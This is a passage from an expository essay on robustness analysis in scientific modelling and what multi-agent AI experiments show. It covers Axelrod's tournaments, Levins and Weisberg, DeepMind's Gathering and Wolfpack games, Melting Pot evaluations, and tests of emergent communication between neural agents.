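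A more serious problem is that the first tournament's winner depended on a few weak programs. Eight programs avoided defecting first, at least until the last moves, and they took the top eight places. They earned almost the same scores against one another, so their order depended mostly on how they scored against the rest, especially two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, by Jim Graaskamp, tit for tat earned 597 points and the runner-up 310. If we delete Graaskamp's program from the published scores, the runner-up finishes ahead of tit for tat, with an average of 514 points to 498.

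The winning strategy can also depend on the payoff values, as it did in simulations by Tobias Kretz that Rapoport and colleagues cite. "Tit for tat does best" is therefore false as a general rule, though a narrower claim about it may still be true.

### Levins and the agreement of false models

The idea behind robustness analysis goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as we would like all at once. Every model therefore contains simplifications we know are false, and we can't always tell whether a result depends on them. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

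He also gave an example of a result that fails this test, the claim that species that multiply quickly have smaller average populations. It can be derived from a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x) / K

Here x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can grow, and K is the number that the environment can support, which varies over time. A high r speeds up recovery when x is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when x is above K. Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if we subtract a term px for animals lost to predators. With K held constant, the population then settles where

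x = K(1 − p/r)

If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original claim as a biological fact.

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not an observation. If we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But if they are all false, or if we don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, and these are the cases in which scientists look for agreement. They also complained, as Bycroft (2010) notes in *Going Outside the Model*, that robustness lacks a proper definition. By their argument, a million of Axelrod's computer tournaments would contain no information about how any two people or governments behave.

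### Weisberg's four steps

The philosopher Michael Weisberg tried to meet this objection by describing more exactly what robustness analysis produces. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, took his main example from models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, a is the rate of capture, and b is the rate at which captured prey become new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for predators and V = m/(ab) for prey, so there are rb/m predators for each prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, which reduces this ratio and leaves more prey for each predator.

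Weisberg's procedure begins by collecting a varied group of models and looking for a result they share. For example, if we limit the prey to the number K that the environment can support, the ratio of predators to prey becomes r(abK − m)/(aKm), which still falls when r falls and m rises. Modellers then look for the common structure that produces the result. In these models, the prey's growth rate r largely controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate m largely controls the number of prey. Modellers then have to say what the mathematics means for real animals. Finally, they look for conditions under which the structure would no longer produce the result.

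This yields a conditional theorem: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will follow. Weisberg thinks such theorems are likely to be true but can't explain or predict a real event by themselves. To do either, someone has to find out whether the structure is present in the real case and whether anything interferes with it.

We can do the same for tit for tat. Other things being equal, if most players reward cooperation and punish defection, moves rarely go wrong, and strategies are judged by total points, then a strategy that starts by cooperating, retaliates and forgives will score near the top. The re-runs contributed most to this theorem when they failed, because each failure identified a condition. We can learn only by observation whether a given office or alliance meets the conditions.

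### Confirmation or discovery

In 2010 the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued that robustness analysis can justify more confidence in a model's conclusion. They distinguished substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller is interested in, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. For example, economists who model why firms cluster in one place have to represent transport costs. Some assume that the cost rises linearly with distance, while others assume that part of the cargo melts on the way, like an iceberg. Firms cluster in both models when transport is cheap enough, so the result doesn't seem to depend on either simplification.

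Alexandrova and Odenbaugh (2011), in *Buyer beware*, replied that robustness analysis is a method of discovery and does not confirm anything. Modellers typically replace only some of their false assumptions, and the result may depend on one they kept. Horn's model of how forests change, for instance, assumes that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one. Horn checked that this assumption made no difference, but did not check other false assumptions. Alexandrova and Odenbaugh also doubted that models are often independent, since modellers in one field choose from the same set of assumptions. They think robustness analysis gives at most a template, such as "feature F may cause behaviour B in some situations", which researchers still have to fill in and test.

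Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that they had never offered agreement among models as a substitute for data, and that it should raise our confidence only if the substantial assumptions are already fairly realistic. They rejected the demand that modellers deal with every false assumption, because no model could meet it. By that standard, a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant would fail to represent gravity at all. They also thought that competition helps, since scientists have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile.

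However, they agreed with their critics that no amount of robustness analysis will confirm a causal mechanism if everyone in a field relies on core assumptions that nobody questions. They denied that economics and biology are in such a state. The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, because both want data before anyone believes a claim about the world. They differ over whether we can learn anything from agreement among models before the data arrive.

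In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen has recently used two rules to defend the view that agreement among different models counts as evidence. When modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that those assumptions matter. When they derive the result without a particular assumption, they should become less confident that the assumption was needed. The gain in evidence is negligible if everyone already knew that the omitted assumption was irrelevant.

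Lehtinen calls this non-empirical confirmation. It strengthens the link between the core of the models and the result, but the data support the result no better than before. Empirical support has to come indirectly, for instance when the same core also produces a different result that observations have confirmed. This concedes a good deal to Orzack and Sober. They and a co-author, McLoone, renewed their criticism in 2025, arguing that a derivation is a logical truth and that learning one can't change an ideal reasoner's probabilities. Lehtinen answers that real modellers don't know everything their assumptions imply. That seems right, since Axelrod had all the programs and was still surprised by which one won.

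Another proposal, from Jonah Schupbach, is that a new test adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the result. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that this account works for models, though it suits cases that draw on empirical data.

Lehtinen also distinguishes models from experiments. Repeating an experiment may teach us something because each outcome is an observation, whereas repeating the same derivation teaches us nothing. So when GPT-4o plays a game, Orzack and Sober's objection applies only to conclusions about what the game represents, not to conclusions about how GPT-4o plays it.

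### What independence is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the models are independent. Suppose we give even odds to the hypothesis that tit for tat succeeds because it retaliates and forgives, rather than because of a quirk in the tournament's design. A new model has a 90 per cent chance of showing the same success if the hypothesis is true, and a 50 per cent chance if it is false, since a quirk may produce the success anyway. Agreement from a new model is therefore 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

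Each independent model that agrees multiplies the odds by 1.8. Five of them turn odds of 1 to 1 into about 18.9 to 1:

1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9

18.9 / (18.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose that all five share the assumption that decides the outcome, such as a field full of forgiving programs. Once one model has shown the success, the other four are certain to show it too, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They multiply the odds by 1, which leaves us with the evidence of a single model:

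1.8 / (1.8 + 1) ≈ 0.64

So the same five agreements can justify a confidence of 95 per cent or of 64 per cent. Most real cases lie in between. For example, if each of the later four models is only 1.1 times as likely to agree when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the confidence is 72 per cent.

A model's failure to show the success counts for more than an agreement. Such a failure is only a fifth as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (0.1/0.5), so four independent agreements and one failure bring the probability of the hypothesis to 68 per cent. This is why it matters whether researchers report the versions that didn't work.

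The factor of 1.8 needs a defence. If a model's outcome has no connection with whether the hypothesis is true, the factor is 1, and a thousand such models leave the hypothesis's probability at 50 per cent. This is a numerical version of Orzack and Sober's objection. Only knowledge of the target can justify a factor above 1.

By this reasoning, Axelrod's two tournaments count for less than two independent tests, because they used the same payoffs and scoring, and entrants to the second had studied the results of the first. Knight and colleagues simulated 78,760,605 tournaments by adding one to four programs in every possible combination, but every tournament kept the original 63 programs and reused results from one large set of matches. We can learn a great deal about that field of programs from these simulations, but they provide far fewer than 78 million pieces of evidence about cooperation.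 The single change that let moves go wrong did break the result, and it was more informative because there had been a real chance that it would.

### Parameters, structure and learning method

The simplest way to test a result is to vary the model's numerical parameters and leave everything else alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, these include the payoffs, the discount factor δ and, for a Q-learner, the learning rate α. An experimenter can also vary the model's structure, for example by adding accidents, a third player, or the freedom to leave a bad partner. A third option is to vary the learning method, or how agents arrive at their behaviour, for example by replacing Q-learners with programs that copy successful neighbours, or with language models.

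Larger changes usually make the versions more independent. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that modellers have reproduced the pesticide result in simulations that follow individual animals instead of using population equations. These simulations also contain false assumptions about how each animal moves and behaves, but there is little reason to expect those assumptions to distort the result in the same way as the equations do.

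Most experiments with AI agents vary only the parameters, because changing a number takes one line of code and a computer can try thousands of values overnight. Researchers who study pricing programs, for instance, often test many learning and exploration rates on one kind of learner. If high prices depend on something peculiar to that learner, every run shares that peculiarity, and we may learn little more from all of them than from the first.

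Language models make it harder to judge what counts as a different method. Two companies' models may have learned from the same books and web pages about the prisoner's dilemma, so replacing one with the other may be a smaller change than it looks, and they might agree because of that shared text. Models from different companies can still differ, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 did in Li and Shirado's game, and agreement is stronger evidence when the models could easily have disagreed.

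When a result recurs across several versions of an experiment, these questions help to decide what the agreement is worth:

- What stayed the same in every version, and could that alone have produced the result?
- Did the researchers vary only parameters, or also the structure and the learning method?
- Before each change, was there real doubt about whether the result would survive?
- Do the agents have a common source, such as the same code, the same training text or designers who knew the earlier results?
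- Did anyone try to break the result, and did they report the versions in which it failed?
- What observation shows that the conditions behind the result also hold in the target?

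## Learning agents that gather apples and hunt in packs

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave learning agents larger neural networks in two small games. The agents became more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other, even though both games can be summarised as a prisoner's dilemma. Loukides thought these DeepMind agents, with their apples and lasers, could teach us nothing. They are tiny by current standards, but few experiments show so clearly how little we can predict about learners' behaviour from a payoff table.

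### Apples and wolves

In the first game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back after a set number of time steps. The agents can also fire a beam in a straight line. An agent that is hit twice leaves the game for a while, and its rival has the apples to itself. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to get more apples later. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

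In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. The reward is higher if both wolves are within the radius, on the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture, between 1 and 2.

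An agent sees only the part of the grid around and ahead of it, as an image of 16 by 21 coloured squares. It has eight actions: four directions of movement, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. There are far too many possible views for the table that a simple Q-learner keeps, so these agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the view and outputs an estimated value for each action. The default network has two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent stores recent experiences and adjusts the network by applying the Q-learning rule to samples of them. Each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings and does not model the other's learning.

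After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more where apples grew back slowly or a hit kept the rival out for longer. In Wolfpack, a higher group reward and a larger capture radius both led to more wolves per capture. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, and others by finding the prey and waiting for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues call their approach descriptive. They ask what social effects emerge when every agent uses a particular learning rule, whereas most earlier research on learning in such games asked what each agent should do. They also compare the agents with people only where cooperation comes from habit, because this type of learning is a candidate theory of how animals form habits. In DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues are more ambitious. They treat the agents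 as an approximation to the rational agent of economics, and hope that such models will help people understand and control the economy, traffic and the environment. The paper's description seems better, since an agent that never considers what its rival is learning is a poor substitute for a fully rational one.

### From a thousand steps to four payoffs

In Gathering, "cooperating" and "defecting" describe an agent's policy, its whole way of choosing actions, rather than any single step of a 1,000-step episode. To compare the game with the prisoner's dilemma, Leibo and colleagues first trained agents where apples were plentiful and agents removed by hits returned quickly, and treated the resulting peaceful policies as cooperators. Policies trained where apples were scarce and removals were long served as defectors. The researchers then paired these policies for repeated episodes until the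 average rewards settled. The average for two cooperators gives R, the average for two defectors gives P, and the mixed pairs give S and T.

Leibo and colleagues call the resulting table a social dilemma if R is higher than both P and S, if 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. A prisoner's dilemma has both. With greed alone, the game is *chicken*, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. With fear alone, it is a *stag hunt*, in which a player does best when both hunt the stag and worst when hunting it alone. They call the original long game a *sequential social dilemma* if, from at least one of its states, some cooperating and defecting policies produce payoffs that meet these conditions.

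In Gathering, most of the settings that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed is the temptation to knock out the rival and take every apple, and fear is the worry that the rival will do the same. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent with an aggressive partner never gets that time alone, which is why P is higher than S. Wolfpack was also a prisoner's dilemma at some settings, but at others it was chicken or a stag hunt.

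The reduction involves some judgement because aggression is a matter of degree. Researchers need one threshold below which a policy counts as cooperative and another above which it counts as defecting, and policies in between count as neither. The definition requires only that suitable policies exist, so a game can be a sequential social dilemma even if no learner finds them. It assumes that both players face the same payoffs, but *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to unequal players by requiring each player's own payoffs to meet the conditions.

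### One change with opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues next kept the games the same and varied how much an agent valued later rewards, how many past experiences it stored, and how many hidden units its network had.

| Change to both agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More aggression | More lone captures |
| Store of 1,000,000 experiences instead of 100,000 | Less aggression | Fewer lone captures |
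| Larger neural network | More aggression | Fewer lone captures |

In Gathering, more patient agents were more likely to learn to attack, which is surprising because patience helps cooperation in the folk theorem. The likely reason is that firing at a rival takes time now and brings apples only later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now. With a factor of 0.9, it would be worth 0.07, hardly enough to fight for. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents didn't learn to attack. The effect of patience doesn't contradict the folk theorem, which assumes players who can already carry out any strategy.

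A larger store of experience gives an agent more practice against its partner. In Gathering, this practice helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves coordinate.

Network size was the one change that had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by what the agents have to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but an attacker has to line up its beam with a moving target. Defection is therefore the harder skill, and a larger network is better at learning it. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder skill, because a lone wolf only has to catch the prey, whereas cooperating wolves also have to keep track of each other.

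A two-by-two table leaves all this out, because in the table cooperating and defecting each take a single choice. Someone who knew only that both games were prisoner's dilemmas would have wrongly expected the larger network to have the same effect in each. The payoffs do differ in size between the games, and some Wolfpack settings aren't prisoner's dilemmas, so the payoffs might explain some of the difference. But in Gathering the larger network was more aggressive however scarce the apples were, and changing the four payoffs can't represent how hard it is to aim.

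The same result limits what we can infer from either grid world. A researcher who had run only Gathering could have reported, from good data, that more capable agents are more aggressive, while one who had run only Wolfpack could have reported the opposite. To apply either finding to warehouse robots, we would need to know whether it is harder for those robots to help each other or to get in each other's way. Leibo and colleagues draw much the same lesson, and describe the choice between a Gathering-like and a Wolfpack-like model as critical.

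Their explanation suggests that larger networks make agents do more of whichever behaviour is harder to learn. This would cover both games, but two games aren't enough to establish it. A direct test would be to make aiming easier in Gathering and check whether the effect of network size disappeared, but none of the three experiments did this.

The Gathering experiment shows that independent learners can come to attack each other without being rewarded for it. It also supports the claim that scarcity raises aggression among deep Q-learners in this game, since the effect held over a range of settings. Neither result shows how AI systems in general tend to behave.

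In the 2017 experiments, the apple gatherers became less aggressive as apples became more plentiful, and the wolves hunted together more as the group reward rose. Later papers sometimes leave out how the results depended on apple supply and group reward. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) says the experiments showed that independent learners converge to defection even when mutual cooperation would be better for everyone. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) makes the broader claim that independent deep learners fail to cooperate in sequential social dilemmas.

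### A stag that moves at random

Gathering and Wolfpack differ in many ways at once. Yasir, Howes and colleagues made smaller changes to a single game in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024). Two agents share a 5 by 5 grid with a stag and two plants. If they reach the stag together, each gets 25 points. An agent that reaches it alone loses 1 point, and a plant is worth 2. The game has eight versions, which differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag does, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random. The agents learned independently using PPO, a more recent method that improves a policy in small steps.

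In five versions the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they settled on plants and rarely earned more than 4 points between them, when they could have earned 50. Longer training and a search for better learning settings made no difference. But the agents could learn to hunt in these versions too. When Yasir and colleagues trained them for a while without any reward for plants and then restored it, they kept hunting often enough to earn far more than 4 points.

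With these retrained hunters and the original foragers, the researchers built payoff tables by the same method as Leibo and colleagues. For the version in which only the stag's movement was random, one agent's average rewards were:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 15.29 | 0.49 |
| Forage | 2.02 | 1.98 |

This is a stag hunt. R is 15.29 and T only 2.02, so there is no greed, but P (1.98) is higher than S (0.49), so there is fear. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting pays better when

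15.29q + 0.49(1 − q) > 2.02q + 1.98(1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 0.10. The same calculation gives about 0.14 and 0.19 for the other two versions in which agents foraged. Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer one. By the usual definition, however, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to do either, and here that is hunting by a wide margin.

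The payoffs therefore give little reason to expect foraging, but they describe agents that already know how to hunt. A beginner chasing an unpredictable stag will probably often arrive alone and lose a point, so the difficulty, as in Wolfpack, is learning to cooperate.

Yasir and colleagues blame the complexity of the environment, meaning the number of its features that are random. Their results only partly support this. Agents foraged when the stag's movement was the only random feature, but hunted in a version where its starting place was also random. It is safer to conclude that a small change in the environment can determine which equilibrium these learners reach, even when the games have the same type of payoff table.

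### Meeting strangers

The agents in all these experiments learned alongside their partners. A self-driving car company can't rely on that, because its cars will share the road with human drivers and other companies' cars. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce Melting Pot, a collection of tests for how trained agents deal with partners they didn't train with.

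Developers may train a group of agents for as long as they like in a game world, called a substrate. For the test, some of these agents enter the same world with a background population of agents they have never encountered. No agent learns during the test. The agents under test may be in the majority or the minority, and a separate test fills the world with copies of one agent to show what happens when every player behaves as it does. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, scaled so that 0 is usually the result of random moves and 1 the result of an agent trained on that very test.

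The first version had 21 worlds and about 85 tests. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms for a billion steps in each world, including prosocial variants that shared their rewards during training. Agents with high training scores often did badly in the tests. In a stag hunt, for example, prosocial agents from two of the algorithms scored about as well as selfish agents in training, but when they met strangers, their scores were closer to random play than the selfish agents' scores were. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

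When agents in an experiment play only against copies of themselves or partners that learned alongside them, their cooperation shows that they can cooperate within that group, but it may not work with other partners. Pricing programs can run into similar trouble with unfamiliar rivals.

Selfish training didn't work in every game either. In Clean Up, berries stop growing if a river gets too dirty, but agents that clean it have less time to pick berries. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

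*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests, and some of the earlier results changed. Prosocial agents were now among the best in versions of the stag hunt, and the algorithm that had come last of the three in 2021 now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason it rose is a component that keeps rewards of very different sizes on a common scale, which it lacked in 2021. If a technical component with no connection to cooperation can reverse such rankings, they are weak evidence about which way of learning makes agents cooperative.

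The scores can also mislead. In a game called Coins, every algorithm appeared to do well, but only because it was compared with random play, which did very badly. None of the agents had learned to cooperate. In one kitchen test, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

### A contest that a hand-written program won

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a public competition they held in 2023. It attracted more than 600 participants. The 23 teams that reached the final evaluation were tested in four worlds, with 51 tests involving background agents whose code the teams couldn't see. Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm.

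The winning entry didn't learn. Its designers wrote separate rules by hand for each of the four worlds, including rules for telling teammates from strangers, and improved them by watching how they performed. For ten days before the final evaluation, teams could also adjust their agents after seeing scores on 12 of the 51 tests, so the tests weren't entirely new to them.

The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they define as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked teams only by the rewards their own agents earned. High-scoring teams often left the strangers around them badly off, and this effect was worst for agents that followed hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and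 recommend that future contests also measure how the strangers fare.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the contest to find out which abilities contributed to the scores. Using labels for what each test demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention, they estimated how well each entry met each demand and how well it did where a demand was absent (its base rate). Top entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have won largely on tests that didn't require cooperation.

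That conclusion fits what the organisers saw in the recordings, but the statistics support it less strongly than they seem to. Most demands were absent from most tests, so an entry that scored well overall would tend to get a high base rate whatever the reason for its success. Tešić and colleagues also kept only seven of the original sixteen demands, and they recommend better labels for future contests.

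### Cooperation with and without access to others' rewards

Recent research on sequential social dilemmas mostly looks for ways to make learners cooperate. A common method is to add a social preference to an agent's reward, so that its reward also depends on how the other agents are doing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for instance, combines altruism with a preference for fairness. Success with this method is evidence that learners of a certain kind cooperate if their designers give them such preferences, but it is little evidence of what they would do without them.

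The condition is also hard to meet outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* points out that such agents usually read the other agents' rewards directly, which is rarely possible elsewhere. A delivery robot, for example, can't read the rewards of another company's robot. The paper studies agents that use their own experience and others' visible behaviour to judge how those others are doing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can keep up cooperation, avoid exploitation and get a partner that would otherwise defect to cooperate.

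*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) studies policies written as program code in a cleaning game and a game much like Gathering. The policies cooperate because they are optimised for the whole group's outcome, which, as the paper notes, isn't the same as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. A company that controls every robot in a warehouse could use such a method, but the result wouldn't show that robots with different owners would cooperate.

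Despite this work, agents still need to be tested with strangers. After their contest, Trivedi and colleagues still described Melting Pot as unsolved, with room for improvement on the vast majority of tests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that tests whether language-model agents can keep cooperating with partners they don't know.

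## Agents that seem to learn to communicate

A recording of Gathering shows when one agent fires at another, but communication is harder to observe. Two programs can exchange symbols thousands of times, and the symbols can match what the programs do next, even if neither program uses what it receives. We need to know whether the agents communicated at all before we ask what we can learn from such an experiment about other AI systems.

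### Referential games

The standard test is a referential game, in which a listener uses a speaker's message to pick out something the speaker has seen. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a 2017 version played by two neural networks. The speaker sees two photographs, say of a dog and a car, with the car marked as the target. The speaker then sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The listener sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and chooses one. If it chooses the car, both networks get a reward. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and the networks learn only from the reward.

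A listener that ignored the symbols would be right half the time. If the listener does much better than that, the symbols must contain information from the speaker, because the listener has no other way to find out which photograph is the target.

In a richer world, where agents also move about or collect things, a higher reward is weaker evidence of communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, point out that one learning method may earn more than another just because its agents act better. A drop in reward when the channel is cut after training isn't conclusive either, since neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, even if the missing part contained nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni add that a message channel gives the networks extra capacity, which may help them learn even if they don't communicate. Researchers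 who study pricing programs have a similar problem distinguishing collusion from merely high prices.

### Messages that matched actions

Lowe and colleagues built one of the simplest games in which agents can both talk and act. Two agents see both sets of payoffs, send each other a message with no payoff penalty, and then choose their actions simultaneously. Their interests only partly overlap. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions and four possible messages. The researchers drew new random payoffs every round so that neither agent could get used to what the other always did. The agents were small neural networks that learned over 250,000 rounds.

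The agents appeared to learn to announce their plans. To measure this, Lowe and colleagues used speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum covers every combination of action and message, and p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the two occur together. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) p(m), every logarithm is log 1, and the total is 0. With two actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. The trained agents scored about 0.2, while agents that sent random messages scored 0.001.

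Speaker consistency measures *positive signalling*, the statistical dependence of an agent's messages on what it observes or does. Communication also requires *positive listening*, where a message changes what its recipient does. Lowe and colleagues found plenty of positive signalling but almost no positive listening.

### One bit sent and none received

To test for listening, the researchers intervened on the messages. They kept one game's payoffs fixed, gave the listener each possible message in turn, and recorded how likely it was to take each action. The *causal influence of communication* uses the same formula as speaker consistency, except that a is now the listener's action and p(a, m) is p(m) multiplied by the listener's probability of taking action a after message m. The researchers averaged the result over many games.

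A small example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose a speaker takes actions 1 and 2 equally often, and always sends X before action 1 and Y before action 2. Each of these two combinations has probability 1/2, and the other two never occur. In bits, with logarithms to base 2, speaker consistency is

2 × 1/2 × log₂ [ (1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2) ] = log₂ 2 = 1

Now suppose the listener takes action 1 with probability 0.7 after X and also after Y. For action 1 and message X, p(a, m) is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and p(a) p(m) is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Their ratio is 1, so the logarithm is 0, and the same holds for the other three combinations of action and message. The speaker's messages therefore have zero causal influence, even though they carry one bit about its plans. If the listener instead took action 1 after X and action 2 after Y, the influence would be one bit.

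The intervention matters because records of what agents sent and did can hide listening that occurs or suggest listening that doesn't. Lowe and colleagues describe a speaker that always tells the truth and a listener that always makes the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so if we average over many random games, the listener's actions look unrelated to the messages. A positive correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions also seems insufficient to show listening, although Lowe and colleagues treat it as sufficient. If the payoffs favour action 1 for both agents in half the games and action 2 in the rest, a listener can choose correctly from the payoffs alone, and its actions will match the speaker's messages every time even if it ignores them.

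In tests on 1,000 games, the messages had almost no influence. The minimum of the published influence measure is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, not zero. With four messages, the minimum is 1.386, and the average was 1.408. The influence was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of these games, and in 99.9 per cent of games in the version with eight actions.

### Why the messages matched anyway

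Lowe and colleagues then changed how the agents trained, to find out where the signalling came from. The table gives speaker consistency in each case.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Agents receive random messages in place of those sent | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

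When random messages replaced the real ones, an agent's messages could no longer reach its partner, but they still predicted the agent's own actions about as well as before. The signalling must therefore have developed for some reason other than its usefulness. The agents' rewards were also about the same in all four cases.

The signalling came from the design of the networks. In a normal agent, the same layers process the payoffs for both actions and messages, and only the final step differs. For the agent to choose good actions, these shared layers have to separate games by which action is best. Messages computed from the same layers therefore tend to vary with the best action, even if the parameters of the message output are random. When agents used separate networks for actions and messages, most or all of the signalling disappeared.

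Both agents could see both payoff tables, so they didn't need the messages and ignored them. When Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, leaving out that agent's message hardly reduced the networks' accuracy.

Even in this experiment, the agents did not learn to tell each other their plans. Repeating the training with different random seeds would not have revealed this, because the correlation between their messages and actions was real and appeared every time. It also appeared in a repeated version of the game with a different learning algorithm. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that this failure is common, but they suspect it can happen wherever actions and messages share layers, which is a common design.

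### Codes that work only in one place

Agents that do communicate may still use a code very unlike a language. Two researchers repeated the game with photographs and then tested the trained networks on pictures of random noise. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, the networks communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs. Their symbols therefore can't have meant "dog" or "car", and the networks probably used them to compare some shallow visual property of the two pictures. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that as long as agents coordinate, most studies don't check whether they interpret their symbols in the same way.

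Human languages are also compositional, so we can work out what a phrase means from the meanings of its parts. Someone who knows "blue square" and "red circle" can understand "blue circle" at once. In another study that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, networks had to communicate about the colours and shapes of objects. They developed a separate symbol for each property only when the researchers allowed very few symbols and removed one agent's memory. Otherwise they developed codes that won the game but lacked this structure.

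Many codes also fail with new partners and, as in the Melting Pot tests, success with familiar partners is a poor predictor of success with strangers. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained six agents separately, each partnered with itself. In their game, a teacher and a student see three items one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items again and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the item. Every agent did this perfectly with itself. In 30 pairings with strangers, the average score was 0.39, with wide variation, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

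Each agent had memorised a private code in training, so it did not need the naming stage. Cope and Schoots then trained agents with a channel that randomly swapped the symbols in every episode. A memorised code no longer worked, so the student had to learn the code from the naming stage each time. Accuracy with agents they had not trained with rose to 0.96. Those agents had the same design and the same kind of training, so we can't tell from this result how well the trained agents would do with one from another laboratory.

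Conflicting interests might also prevent communication, since a selfish agent has little reason to keep a promise to cooperate. Lowe and colleagues let their agents talk before playing a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents earned 1.001 points on average, almost exactly the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. Speaker consistency was 0.

Speaker consistency was also 0 in battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places, so talking could help them both. In both games the payoffs never changed and each agent settled on a single action, so the other agent could learn nothing from a message about it. The zeros therefore don't show that conflict of interests prevented communication. To isolate the effect of conflict, an experimenter would have to vary how far the agents' interests agree while ensuring that they always have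 something to tell each other.

### Names that language models agree on

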